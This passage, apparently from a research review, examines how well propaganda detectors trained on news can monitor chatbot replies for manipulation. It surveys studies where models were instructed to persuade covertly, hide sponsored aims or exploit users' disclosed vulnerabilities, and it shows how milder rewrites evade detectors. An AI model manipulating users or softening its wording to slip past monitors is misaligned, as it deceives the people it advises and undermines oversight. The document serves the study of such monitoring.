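| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 | GPT-4o four times as high, Mistral twice; Llama similar |
| Name calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 | Llama about a third, Mistral about half; GPT-4o similar |
| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 | Higher for all three; GPT-4o three times as high |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 | Higher for all three |
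| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 | Dropped |

The team dropped the doubt technique because its classifier agreed so poorly with people. The classifier mainly flagged questions, whether or not they cast doubt on anyone. The other five techniques make up 68% of the instances annotators marked in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, and the team has no classifier for the rest.

Only the loaded-language classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Among the five remaining techniques, the shortfall was largest for appeal to fear. The annotators largely agreed on where appeals to fear occurred, so a vague category doesn't explain the classifier's lower agreement. GPT-4o's heavy use of fear is therefore a less certain finding than its heavy use of loaded language, especially since the check covered only Llama's articles. Random miscounting is unlikely to produce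 a fourfold difference, but the classifier could inflate it by making more mistakes on GPT-4o's style than on journalists'.

False positives seem most likely for flag-waving, because the classifier reacts to phrases such as "our community" and "our state" in any context. Llama and Mistral scored higher on flag-waving than human writers even in their neutral articles, where they scored lower on most other techniques. Those articles may contain patriotic appeals, or the models may just use "our" more often than reporters do.

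### Harmless sentences that the classifiers flagged

Jose and colleagues read sentences the classifiers had flagged and described typical mistakes. After an earthquake, someone wrote that they were "praying for our state", and the classifier labelled this as flag-waving. The name-calling classifier can flag a report that football fans called a goalkeeper "useless", although the reporter was only relaying the insult. The fear classifier had trouble telling scaremongering from factual reports of risk, such as an article saying that many people wondered when the west coast would have its next major quake. The loaded-language classifier flagged a market report that described sugar prices as "languishing".

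In each case the wording resembles a technique, but the sentence has a different purpose. Telling whether an insult is the writer's own or quoted from someone else often requires the surrounding text, which a classifier that processes one sentence at a time doesn't receive. Jose and colleagues make the same point about exaggeration. A claim that an electoral map is among "the most gerrymandered" may be hyperbole or an accurate description, and it's impossible to tell which from the sentence alone.

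These errors could be more common in assistant replies, although nobody has measured this and I am inferring it from how people use assistants. A user who writes that her manager called her lazy will probably get a reply that repeats the word. Questions about medicines, electrical wiring or an infected tooth call for plain statements of danger. Assistants also ask questions before they give advice, such as "Did your landlord actually give you notice in writing?", and the doubt classifier flagged sentences of this kind. Other errors might be rarer, because assistants seldom write as colourfully as columnists or market reporters.

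Long replies add to the problem. Suppose that each of the five remaining classifiers wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and that the errors are independent. A reply of 20 sentences gives them 100 chances to make a mistake, so the probability of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With an error rate of 0.1%, the probability of at least one false flag in a reply is still about 0.10. In practice, the share of replies with a false flag would be lower because errors would cluster. For example, a reply about an infected tooth may contain several sentences about danger that the detector wrongly flags. A monitor could require several flags before it raises an alarm, but it would then miss a reply with only one manipulative sentence.

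*PCoT* (2025) detects disinformation by having language models first look for persuasion strategies. On average, five models found at least one strategy in 92% of the disinformation and 72% of the credible texts, which often appeal to authority simply by citing experts. A detector that flagged every text with a strategy would have a precision of about 0.56 if half the texts were disinformation, and about 0.013 if 1% were. The presence of a strategy is therefore weak evidence that a text is disinformation, and probably also weak evidence that a chatbot's reply is manipulative.

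### Studies that carried over only a list of categories

Other studies have looked for propaganda or persuasion in model text without first asking a model to write propaganda articles. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scored chatbots' answers to open questions. *Among Them* (2025) and *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) tagged messages that models sent to each other in simulations. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) labelled posts on a social network for AI agents. All four gave a general language model a set of categories and had it do the labelling, instead of using a classifier trained on news.

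| Study | What it took from earlier work | What did the labelling | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and colleagues | Labelled news, used to train detectors | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Three annotators, 200 articles |
| Huang and colleagues | Narrative frames and technique keywords from research on Chinese state propaganda | GPT-4o | One annotator, 60 answers per model for propaganda |
| *Among Them* | 25 techniques from rhetoric and social psychology | Gemini Flash 1.5 | 11 games with 509 tags |
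| Bao | The same 25 techniques | A separate language model | None |
| Jose, Nair and Greenstadt | A definition of propaganda from communication and news research | GPT-4o mini | Two experts, 800 posts |

The texts in Huang and colleagues' study most resemble ordinary assistant replies. The team turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions, such as what effects corporate layoffs have on society, and removed names, places and dates. They put each question to DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, and collected 7,200 answers. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 3 on five dimensions of Chinese state propaganda, including slogans, emotional symbols and selective use of information. An answer counted as propaganda if it scored at least 1 on any dimension.

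GPT-4o labelled 6.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 4.8% of o3-mini-high's as propaganda in Simplified Chinese, and 2.4% and 1.6% in Traditional Chinese. In English, it labelled three of 2,400 answers as propaganda. These shares are small even though the threshold was low and the questions came from news. The news corpora and the articles written on request contain a far higher share of propaganda.

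A rubric can catch some problems that a word-based detector probably can't, as one of the flagged answers shows. The prompt asked how cultural events and cooperation between local governments might help a regional economy recover. DeepSeek-R1's Simplified Chinese answer used only Chinese examples and mentioned no problems with them. Its Traditional Chinese answer cited festivals and cultural centres in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and its English answer cited Austin and Liverpool. The fault, if there is one, is in the choice of examples. The news annotation rules exclude this kind of selection, but Huang and colleagues' rubric covers it explicitly.

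The label could count ordinary tailoring as propaganda, because many people who write in Simplified Chinese live in mainland China and may want examples from there. GPT-4o also comes from the same company as one of the two models it judged, which is a reason for some caution in comparing them.

In the human check on the DeepSeek-R1 answers, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.92. Recall from a sample with many flagged answers can be much too high when flagged answers are rare in the full set, as they are here. Huang and colleagues describe the sample as 30 flagged and 30 unflagged answers, but their scores fit only 15 flagged and 45 unflagged ones. The annotator would then have agreed with 12 of the 15 flags and found one missed case among the 45 unflagged answers. In the full set, GPT-4o flagged 112 DeepSeek-R1 answers and left 3,488 unflagged. If one in 45 of the unflagged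 answers was propaganda, it missed about 78. At a precision of 0.80, about 90 of its flags were right, so its recall would be 90/168, or about 0.54. This estimate depends on a single missed answer and could be far off in either direction.

The two simulations had no user. *Among Them* describes 640 games in which five players, all language models, moved around a map, and four of them tried to work out which one was secretly eliminating the others. Gemini Flash 1.5 put 23,571 tags on their discussions and found 22 of the 25 techniques, all except self-deprecation, humour and sarcasm. Appeal to logic, defined as using facts, evidence or reasoning, was one of the two most common, so the total counts all persuasion, including fair persuasion. Gemini's agreement with human annotations was 0.56, where 1 is perfect.

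Bao applied the same 25 categories to a simulated election on a copy of Twitter, where 16 voters and two candidates, all language models, exchanged messages. The tagger assigned 125,254 techniques to 43,037 posts and comments, nearly three per message despite a 280-character limit. Vagueness was among the five most common. In *Among Them* this label meant dodging specifics under scrutiny, but here a lack of detail may reflect the character limit, so the label may not mean the same thing. Bao concludes that the models used a wider range of techniques than earlier work had found. Without human labels, it's impossible to tell how much of the increase comes from the models and how much from a tagger that applied the labels more freely.

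Jose, Nair and Greenstadt studied posts from Moltbook, a site where people set up AI agents that post by themselves. Two of the three had worked on the news-trained detectors, but here they wrote a prompt for GPT-4o mini, which labelled 6.3% of 673,127 posts as propaganda. Five out of six of those posts were not about politics. Two experts checked a sample, and their kappa was 0.64 and 0.67 with the model and 0.66 with each other. The annotators of the Llama articles had reached at least 0.81, although the samples and instructions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, people may find it harder to recognise propaganda when nobody has asked the writer to make it extreme. Disagreement between human labellers also limits how precisely any detector can be validated.

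*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which flagged tactics in live chatbot replies, also used a different list. Its 17 tactics, such as flattery and scarcity, came from research on conversations in which people ask chatbots for advice.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have run a news-trained detector on ordinary assistant replies and compared its flags with human judgments of manipulation. The detector's precision and recall on such replies are therefore unknown, and they can't be inferred from scores on articles that language models were asked to write.

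Such a study would take a lot of work, mainly because manipulative replies are probably rare. If one reply in a thousand is manipulative, annotators would have to read about 100,000 random replies, along with the conversations around them, to find 100 examples. Reading only the flagged replies takes much less work and is enough to estimate precision, but annotators would learn nothing about the cases the detector missed.

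Annotating a sample of unflagged replies as well gives only limited help in estimating recall. If annotators read 500 of them and find no manipulation, the true rate among unflagged replies could still be as high as about 0.6% (3/500, by the statistical rule of three). That is six times the assumed rate of 0.1% for all replies, so the detector could have caught nearly all of the manipulation or almost none of it. Researchers can get more positive examples by telling a model to manipulate users, but they then measure recall on manipulation produced under instruction.

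## Polished, hedged prose and the loss of word-level cues

The news-trained detector flagged 99% of GPT-4o's propaganda articles, which were deliberately heated. Assistants usually write more calmly, and a detector that relies on charged words may miss manipulation in polite, qualified sentences. Researchers have tested part of this by using language models to make persuasive texts milder or stronger, then checking what detectors still catch.

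### Intensity, influence and manipulation

Intensity is a property of style. "This budget is an absolute disgrace" is more intense than "This budget has problems." Influence is a change in what a reader believes or does. A flat sentence such as "The last ferry leaves at six" can change someone's plans for the evening, while a rant may have no effect. Whether influence is manipulative depends on how it works. The ferry sentence is useful information if it is true, but it is manipulation if the speaker knows about a later ferry and wants a guest to leave.

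Intensity, influence and manipulation each need a different measurement. Readers can compare the intensity of two texts just by reading them. To measure influence, researchers have to check what people believe or choose afterwards. To judge manipulation, someone also has to know the facts and often the speaker's aims.

Even openly manipulative wording is an unreliable sign of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments that used a language model to detect cues such as appeals to fear or guilt in conversations about public policy. It detected them in 30.3% of replies from explicitly steered models and 8.8% of replies from models with less explicit instructions. Some cues correlated significantly with changes in people's beliefs, but the correlations were mixed.

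### Making persuasive language milder or stronger

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, studied only the intensity of persuasive language. They had models rewrite short texts from news, debates and chats to sound more or less persuasive, producing 2,697 pairs. Three annotators judged which text in each pair used more persuasive language, and by how much on a scale from 1 to 3. The team then trained a model to predict the average judgment. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the annotators' scores, compared with 0.388 for a baseline that used only the difference in length.

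All five language models tested could raise or lower the intensity of persuasive language on request. When told only to paraphrase a text as "a helpful assistant", they tended to lower it. Annotators confirmed this for Llama 3, rating the original as more persuasive by 1.13 points on average. Part of the drop may come from the choice of texts, which were already persuasive and so had more room to become milder than stronger. The effect also depended on the model's assigned role. As a tabloid journalist, Llama 3 tended to raise the intensity even when asked only to paraphrase.

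An assistant that summarises a slanted article could therefore pass on its claims in calmer words. The words most typical of the stronger rewrites included "truly", "must", "shocking" and "absolutely", and those most typical of the milder ones included "might", "potentially" and "it seems". "Shocking" and "absolutely" were also among the strongest signs of propaganda for the classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on news sentences. A milder rewrite is likely to lose some of the words such a classifier depends on, even if its claims are no fairer.

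### The Persuaficial benchmark

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such rewriting affects detection. Its benchmark, Persuaficial, starts with 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive English texts from each of three collections of human writing: the 2023 SemEval news corpus, posts on X by diplomats and officials, and debates from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum.

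GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B then each produced new versions of every persuasive text in four ways. They paraphrased the text at the same level of persuasion, rewrote it to be more subtly persuasive, rewrote it to be more strongly persuasive, and wrote a new persuasive text from a neutral one-sentence summary (the open-ended method). Including news texts in five more languages, the models generated about 65,000 texts.

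The same four models served as zero-shot detectors. The prompt defined persuasive text as language used to influence readers, listed six broad groups of techniques, and told the model to answer no when it wasn't fully sure. On the English texts, the average changes in F1 compared with the human originals were:

| Method | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.67% lower |
| Subtle rewrite | 20.42% lower |
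| Intensified rewrite | 5.33% higher |
| Open-ended | 9.75% higher |

These are relative changes averaged over four detectors and three datasets, and the results for subtle rewrites vary widely around their average. On SemEval news, GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.40, a relative drop of 46%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. The pattern was the same in the five other languages, where GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 0.42 and 0.46 on subtle rewrites and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 0.68 and 0.70.

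### False alarms behind the F1 scores

The gap between the two detectors looks different once false alarms are taken into account. The paper reports only F1 scores for the detectors, but the false alarms can be worked out from them because every test on a dataset used the same 500 non-persuasive texts. With 500 persuasive texts in each test as well,

F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + 500).

On open-ended news texts, GPT-4.1 Mini had an F1 of 0.8969 for three of the four generating models. Identical scores suggest that it caught all 500 texts each time. In that case FP = 1000/0.8969 − 1000, or about 115, so it wrongly flagged 23% of the non-persuasive texts. Putting 115 into the formula for the human originals, where F1 was 0.7398, gives 361 persuasive texts found out of 500. The other detectors' scores also work out to whole numbers of texts, so the assumption is almost certainly right. For SemEval news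 in English, the results are:

| Detector | F1, human originals | F1, subtle rewrites | Human originals found | Subtle rewrites found | Non-persuasive texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 72% | 31% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 77% | 38% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 81% | 64% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 89% | 71% | 46% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash kept a fairly high F1 partly because it flagged nearly half of the non-persuasive texts. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged subtle rewrites only slightly more often than non-persuasive texts, so its answers on them were close to useless. On subtle rewrites, all four detectors scored below 0.667, the F1 from flagging every text, but F1 understates how well the better two did. Gemma classified about 65% of the texts correctly and Gemini about 62%, compared with about 50% for flagging everything.

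The ChangeMyView results are weak evidence about detection. The four detectors' F1 scores on the human originals ranged from 0.62 to 0.667, no better than flagging every post. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 407 of the 500 persuasive posts and 399 of the 500 non-persuasive ones. This is probably because the forum's labels usually record whether a post succeeded in persuading, while nearly every post tries to, so a detector that looks for attempts will also flag the failures. Without this dataset, the average drop for subtle rewrites is about 25% instead of 20%.

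The detectors' cautious prompt probably contributed to the drop, since subtle texts are hard to classify with confidence. All four detectors are also much less capable than the best current models, which may perform better.

None of them had been trained on labelled news for this task either, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a news-trained detector would do. There is reason to expect a large drop in performance for a detector that relies on words like "shocking", but that is a prediction, and its size is unknown.

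### Human-written texts on one side of the test

All the non-persuasive texts in Persuaficial are human-written, even in the tests of machine-written persuasion. A detector could therefore score well by treating machine style as a sign of persuasion.

This probably had little effect on the published scores. The detectors received no training examples, so they couldn't learn the shortcut from the benchmark. A machine also wrote the paraphrases, but it was meant to keep the persuasion at the same level. F1 hardly changed on them, which suggests that machine authorship alone made little difference. If the detectors did tend to flag machine prose, their scores on subtle rewrites would have been even lower without that tendency.

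The problem would be much worse for a detector trained on this data. Modzelewski and colleagues trained classifiers to separate GPT-4.1 Mini's texts from the human originals using only measures of style. The best were right 76% of the time for paraphrases, 87% for subtle rewrites and 98% for open-ended texts. A detector trained on the open-ended texts could therefore score almost perfectly just by recognising GPT-4.1 Mini's style. It could then flag nearly every reply from an assistant.

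A better test would include machine rewrites of the non-persuasive texts. Persuaficial lacks these, so it can't be used to measure how often a detector would raise false alarms on neutral machine prose, which is most of what a chatbot monitor would read.

### Better hidden or just milder

A detector may miss a subtle rewrite because it can't detect the persuasion that remains, or because the rewrite is less persuasive, in which case the miss matters less. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure the texts' effect on readers.

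They did check the quality of 400 generated English texts. Two annotators agreed that 88.2% kept the facts, contained persuasion and followed the instruction, and 97.69% passed when the factual criterion was left out. But a text counted as persuasive if it used any one of six broad strategies, including a statement backed by an explanation or appeal. Many fair arguments would meet that standard, so the check doesn't show that a rewrite is as strong as the original, let alone that it is manipulative.

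Pauli and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect the rewrites are milder. "Might" was typical of texts that models had rewritten to sound less persuasive, and in Persuaficial it is more common in texts meant to persuade more subtly. Models may respond to both requests in much the same way. Running Pauli and colleagues' scoring model on the Persuaficial pairs could test this, but it would measure only intensity, and measuring influence would require human readers.

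An experiment with shoppers suggests that both explanations are partly right. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
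|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's influence by about 20 percentage points, but the chatbot still led 14 percentage points more people to choose a sponsored book than listing those books first did. People were about half as good at spotting hidden persuasion as open persuasion, with those who noticed no bias scored as zero for accuracy. Subtle text that a detector misses therefore can't be assumed harmless, although the size of the effect in book shopping may not carry over to politics or health.

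### What changes in the wording

Modzelewski and colleagues also compared 196 features of style in the 1,500 human originals and their machine versions. For each feature they computed a paired Cohen's *d*, which expresses the average change as a multiple of how much the change varies from pair to pair. If Δ is the value in the machine version minus the value in the original,

*d* = (mean of Δ) / (standard deviation of Δ).

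Suppose that five originals, each 100 words long, never use "might", and that one of the five rewrites uses it once. The differences are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.2. The standard deviation is

√[(4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 4] ≈ 0.447,

so *d* is 0.2/0.447, or about 0.45. This happens to be the actual figure for "might" in GPT-4.1 Mini's subtle rewrites. A *d* of this size can thus arise even when most rewrites don't contain the word at all, which limits its use as a cue for judging a single text.

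"Might" was among the twenty features that differed most in the subtle rewrites by GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma and Gemini, but not in Llama's. The published figures for Gemma and Gemini are identical to four decimal places for all twenty features, almost certainly because of a copying error, so only one of those two sets of figures counts as evidence. Plain declarative sentences also made up more of the text in all the subtle rewrites, with *d* between 0.39 and 0.47. The models seem to have replaced some questions and exclamations with statements.

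The most consistent difference was a denser and more varied vocabulary, but this has little to do with subtlety. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the share of distinct content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) rose by a *d* of 0.82 in both the paraphrases and the subtle rewrites, and by even more in the intensified and open-ended texts. The machine versions also repeated fewer words. These are signs that a model wrote the text, so a detector that treated them as signs of persuasion would tend to flag any assistant's replies.

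Other changes depended on the instruction. Intensified rewrites had more comparative and superlative adverbs, such as "more" and "best", and open-ended texts had more imperatives, which are also common in ordinary advice. "Might" became more common in subtle rewrites, probably because of the request to be subtle, since it was not among the twenty largest differences for any model's paraphrases.

### Two uses of "might"

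Models use "might" more often when they hide persuasion, but honest advisers also use it when the evidence is uncertain, so the word is a weak cue on its own. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the study of such words, called hedges, to the linguist George Lakoff in the 1970s. Hedges let speakers show how firmly they commit to a claim, but in language models they often don't match the model's internal confidence.

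In the example of the vote on the water utility, suppose the assistant writes, "A sale might reduce the number of burst pipes." If it found two good studies that disagree, the sentence is a fair summary. If every study it found showed no improvement, "might" makes an unsupported selling point hard to challenge, because it claims only that a reduction is possible. The sentence is the same in both cases, so no detector can tell them apart without comparing the sentence with the evidence.

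The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) counts hedges as a sign of openness, on the grounds that they make the other person less inclined to argue. That is welcome in an honest discussion, but it could also make a reader less wary of manipulation.

Hedging can also make people reject a claim. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging an AI's wrong answers cut acceptance from 59% to 34%, as a hedge should. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, it sometimes hedged correct answers, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. This second figure comes from only 13 turns, but if the effect is real, an assistant could steer someone away from a good option just by expressing doubt about it.

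The shopping chatbots similarly added caveats and warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones. The gap was 55 percentage points when the chatbots persuaded openly and 38 points when they had to hide their aim. Of the eleven strategies that Salvi and colleagues examined, this one had the strongest association with people choosing a sponsored book. The chatbots chose their own strategies, so the experiment doesn't prove that the caveats caused people's choices.

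Counting hedges would miss this pattern because a count doesn't show which option the hedges apply to. A detector could compare how a reply treats each option, but a good adviser also expresses more doubts about the worse one. Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random in their experiment, so they knew the uneven caveats didn't reflect the quality of the books. Without random assignment, a monitor of real conversations would have to assess the options itself.

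Hedging is not a reliable sign of machine persuasion either. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), where people and language models tried to sway quiz-takers, the models wrote more confidently and the people used hedging terms about 40% more often.

### Word counts on assistant replies

Evidence from assistant replies is more encouraging for detection, though not for detection by individual words. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant with a hidden goal, such as getting a customer to take a voucher instead of a refund. Some replies argued for the company's option on its merits, while others exploited something the customer had disclosed, such as anxiety or a shortage of money.

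The team measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. Simple classifiers based on words and word pairs reached 83% to 86% at finding exploitative pushes among all replies, but only 67% to 70% at separating exploitative pushes from other pushes. Words and word pairs were thus fairly good indicators that a reply was pushing something, but much worse indicators of whether the push was exploitative.

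Fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa models reached 86% to 87% on the harder task from the reply alone, so the text held more information than word counts could capture. Detectors trained on the original replies lost only 1.3 points when another model paraphrased them, and 3.2 points when the paraphrases also had to avoid giveaway phrases such as "since you" and "given your". The loss in Persuaficial was much larger, but these detectors had trained on the same kind of conversation they were tested on, and the paraphrasing model was not asked to make the persuasion subtler.

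Jiang and colleagues also had assistants hide their goal by giving only plain facts. Detectors that read both the customer's message and the reply still separated exploitative pushes from other pushes, with an AUROC of 90.6%. But detectors that read only the reply did no better than guessing at whether a push came from the company's instructions or the model's own inclination, with an AUROC of 48%.

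## Replies addressed to one person who asked for advice

News detectors were trained on texts that no reader had requested. A columnist who writes "Stop paying them" about a water company is calling for a boycott. An assistant might write the same words to a man who has cancelled his gym membership, is still being charged and asks what to do, and there they are the instruction he asked for. The same wording may therefore deserve different labels in the two settings, which is concept shift.

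The difference lies in the circumstances, *c*, which here means whether the reader asked. A detector that receives only the text *x* can learn no more than an average over them:

P(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*y*|*x*, *c*) P(*c*|*x*), summed over *c*

Suppose "Stop paying them" is manipulative 60% of the time when nobody asked for advice and 2% of the time when somebody did. Nobody asks for advice in news articles, so a detector trained well on news gives the sentence a 0.60 probability of being manipulative. If 95% of the chatbot replies containing the sentence answer a request for advice, the correct probability for those replies overall is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049. A detector that also read the user's message could in principle distinguish the two cases, but it couldn't learn the 2% from news articles because they contain no examples of requested advice.

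The same shift can make a harmless sentence faulty. A magazine can report that ibuprofen eases back pain without listing everyone who should avoid it. But if a user has just mentioned her stomach ulcer, an assistant that tells her the same thing should also warn her that ibuprofen can make ulcers worse.

People who ask for advice often act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had talked about hobbies. One would expect an adviser people find useful to have this much influence, so a monitor can't treat a change in behaviour as a sign of manipulation. A user who asks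 for advice accepts being influenced, but not by false claims or for a hidden purpose.

### The Spontaneous Persuasion audit

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) counted persuasion techniques in everyday conversations where nobody had asked to be persuaded. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. The five models that answered were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. The team ran every combination with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations (40 × 15 × 5 × 2).

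Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies for 40 techniques from an existing taxonomy. When the models were not instructed to persuade, it found at least one technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 turns. It also labelled 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the original posts and found at least one technique in 63.4% of them.

Logical appeal was the most common technique, appearing in 68.9% of model turns and 22.6% of human comments. In mental-health conversations, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of turns, compared with 19.6% overall. The labelling prompt's example of encouragement is telling a smoker that wanting to try again is a sign of strength, which most people would consider ordinary kindness.

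If nearly every turn contains a technique, a monitor learns almost nothing from finding one. The mix of techniques is more informative. These shares include some that I worked out from the published differences:

| Technique | Models, no instruction | Models told to persuade | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing (casting a situation in a better or worse light) | 34.3% | 52.7% | 4.9% |
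| Reflective thinking (prompting users to reason about their own case) | 21.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

When prompted to persuade, the models largely stopped including questions that asked users to think for themselves. The absence of these questions may therefore be a better warning sign than the presence of a technique. But the prompt was to convince the user that the model's answer was correct, so some of the drop may reflect that wording.

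The figures for individual techniques are rough. Two expert annotators labelled 53 model replies and discussed their disagreements. Their kappa was then 0.85 with every decision weighted equally but only 0.60 with every technique weighted equally, so they agreed less about the rarer techniques. On 65 Reddit comments, both kappas were about 0.91. Gemini's labels had a precision of 58% on the model replies, even though a label counted as correct if either expert had used it. The prompt also asked for at most three techniques per turn, so a fourth would go uncounted.

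The finding that nearly every reply contains a technique is better supported. The tagger's other score, 98.1%, corresponds to 52 of the 53 replies and most likely means that at least one suggested label was right in each of those 52. If so, the experts also found a technique in nearly every reply. The taxonomy is broad enough to cover almost anything a helpful assistant writes, no matter who applies it.

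I would put less weight on the gap between models and people, because some of the human comments reacted to political headlines rather than giving advice, and a short comment has less room for a technique than a long reply. The tagger also did worse on the comments, where the equivalent score was 73.3%.

The users were simulated, too, and each kept to one assigned style. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found manipulative cues more often in replies to simulated users than in replies to real people. When the researchers told the model to manipulate, the paper's judge found such cues in 64.5% of replies to simulated users, about twice the share with real people. When the model had a hidden goal but no such instruction, the share was 22.3%, about two and a half times the share with real people. Simulation is unlikely to have inflated the audit's total, since even very different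 users would probably get explanations and encouragement, but the balance between techniques could well change with real users.

### Counting good reasons as persuasion

The audit is arguably weak evidence about news-trained detectors, because its taxonomy counts sound reasoning as persuasion, whereas news lists concentrate on fallacies and emotional appeals. The audit's labelling prompt illustrates logical appeal with a plain explanation of how nicotine patches work. No annotator following the news rules would mark that passage, and a detector trained on such annotations has no label for it.

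A narrow list of cues can separate ordinary help from deliberate manipulation, at least when the manipulation is heavy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* has the best evidence for this. Its judge checked for only eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found a cue in 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model was simply helping someone reach a decision, compared with 64.5% in the conversations with explicit instructions to manipulate.

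Even with a narrow list of techniques, finding one in a reply doesn't prove manipulation. Casting doubt on information from other people or institutions was one of the more prominent cues in conversations where the model was only helping. A careful adviser does this whenever a user brings up a dubious news story. The judge was right about 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Human experts and laypeople often disagreed on such cases as well, so more training data might not help much unless the definitions improve.

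Leaving out logic and evidence is also a problem, because they can be very effective. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a prompt that told models to supply information was 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift in opinion of about 0.3 percentage points. Across strategies, the correlation between the density of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.99. But in the harmful-manipulation experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's position.

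This doesn't make a reply full of facts manipulative. If the facts are true and fairly chosen, the reply influences the user as an adviser should. But an assistant could deliberately mislead a user with a selection of accurate figures, and checking the reply against a list of emotional techniques would find nothing. Broad lists flag nearly everything, while narrow ones miss some of the most effective means of influence. With either kind, someone has to judge whether the reply's reasons are good, not just recognise that it contains reasons.

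### Sentences, turns and conversations

News detectors take a sentence or an article as input. A chat has no exact equivalent of either, since a reply may depend on something the user wrote four messages earlier.

In an invented conversation, Dana has a job offer in another city and asks an assistant to help her decide. She says she still regrets turning down a similar job five years ago. The assistant asks what matters to her, and she names interesting work and living near her sister, who has just had a baby. The assistant suggests starting with the work, since it will fill most of her week, and asks how the two jobs compare. Dana thinks the new one is more interesting. "Then it's better on the thing you put first," the assistant replies, "and you told me how much you regretted saying no last time." Dana asks what she should do. "From what you've told me, accept the offer. Shall I help you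 write the email?"

No single reply is objectionable. Starting with the work is sensible, the remark about regret is accurate, and the final instruction is what Dana requested. But the discussion no longer mentions the sister. Dana also listed work first but never said it mattered more, and the assistant treated the order of her list as a ranking. A classifier given only the last sentence has just an offer of help with an email to assess, while the whole last turn adds a recommendation and a reason for it. Detecting what was left out requires the full conversation.

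Even that reader might hesitate to call this manipulation, since a well-meaning friend could make the same mistake. The case for calling it manipulation would be much stronger if the assistant regularly left out people's reasons for staying while repeating their reasons for leaving. Finding that pattern would require comparing many conversations.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that whole conversations are a better unit for people to judge than single turns. In the study, 1,035 participants discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing, for five to ten turns each. The model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, in four of the six conditions. When two annotators labelled the tactic in single turns, their agreement was only 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.80 when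 they rated whether a conversation pursued a hidden incentive. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the second figure rests on 17 conversations and choosing a tactic from a long list is harder than rating one question from 1 to 5.

The human ratings separated the two kinds of conversation well, averaging 4.54 for those with a hidden aim and 1.42 for those without. A language model using the same scale gave averages of 2.17 and 1.17. A detector can therefore miss what people see in a conversation even when it has the full transcript.

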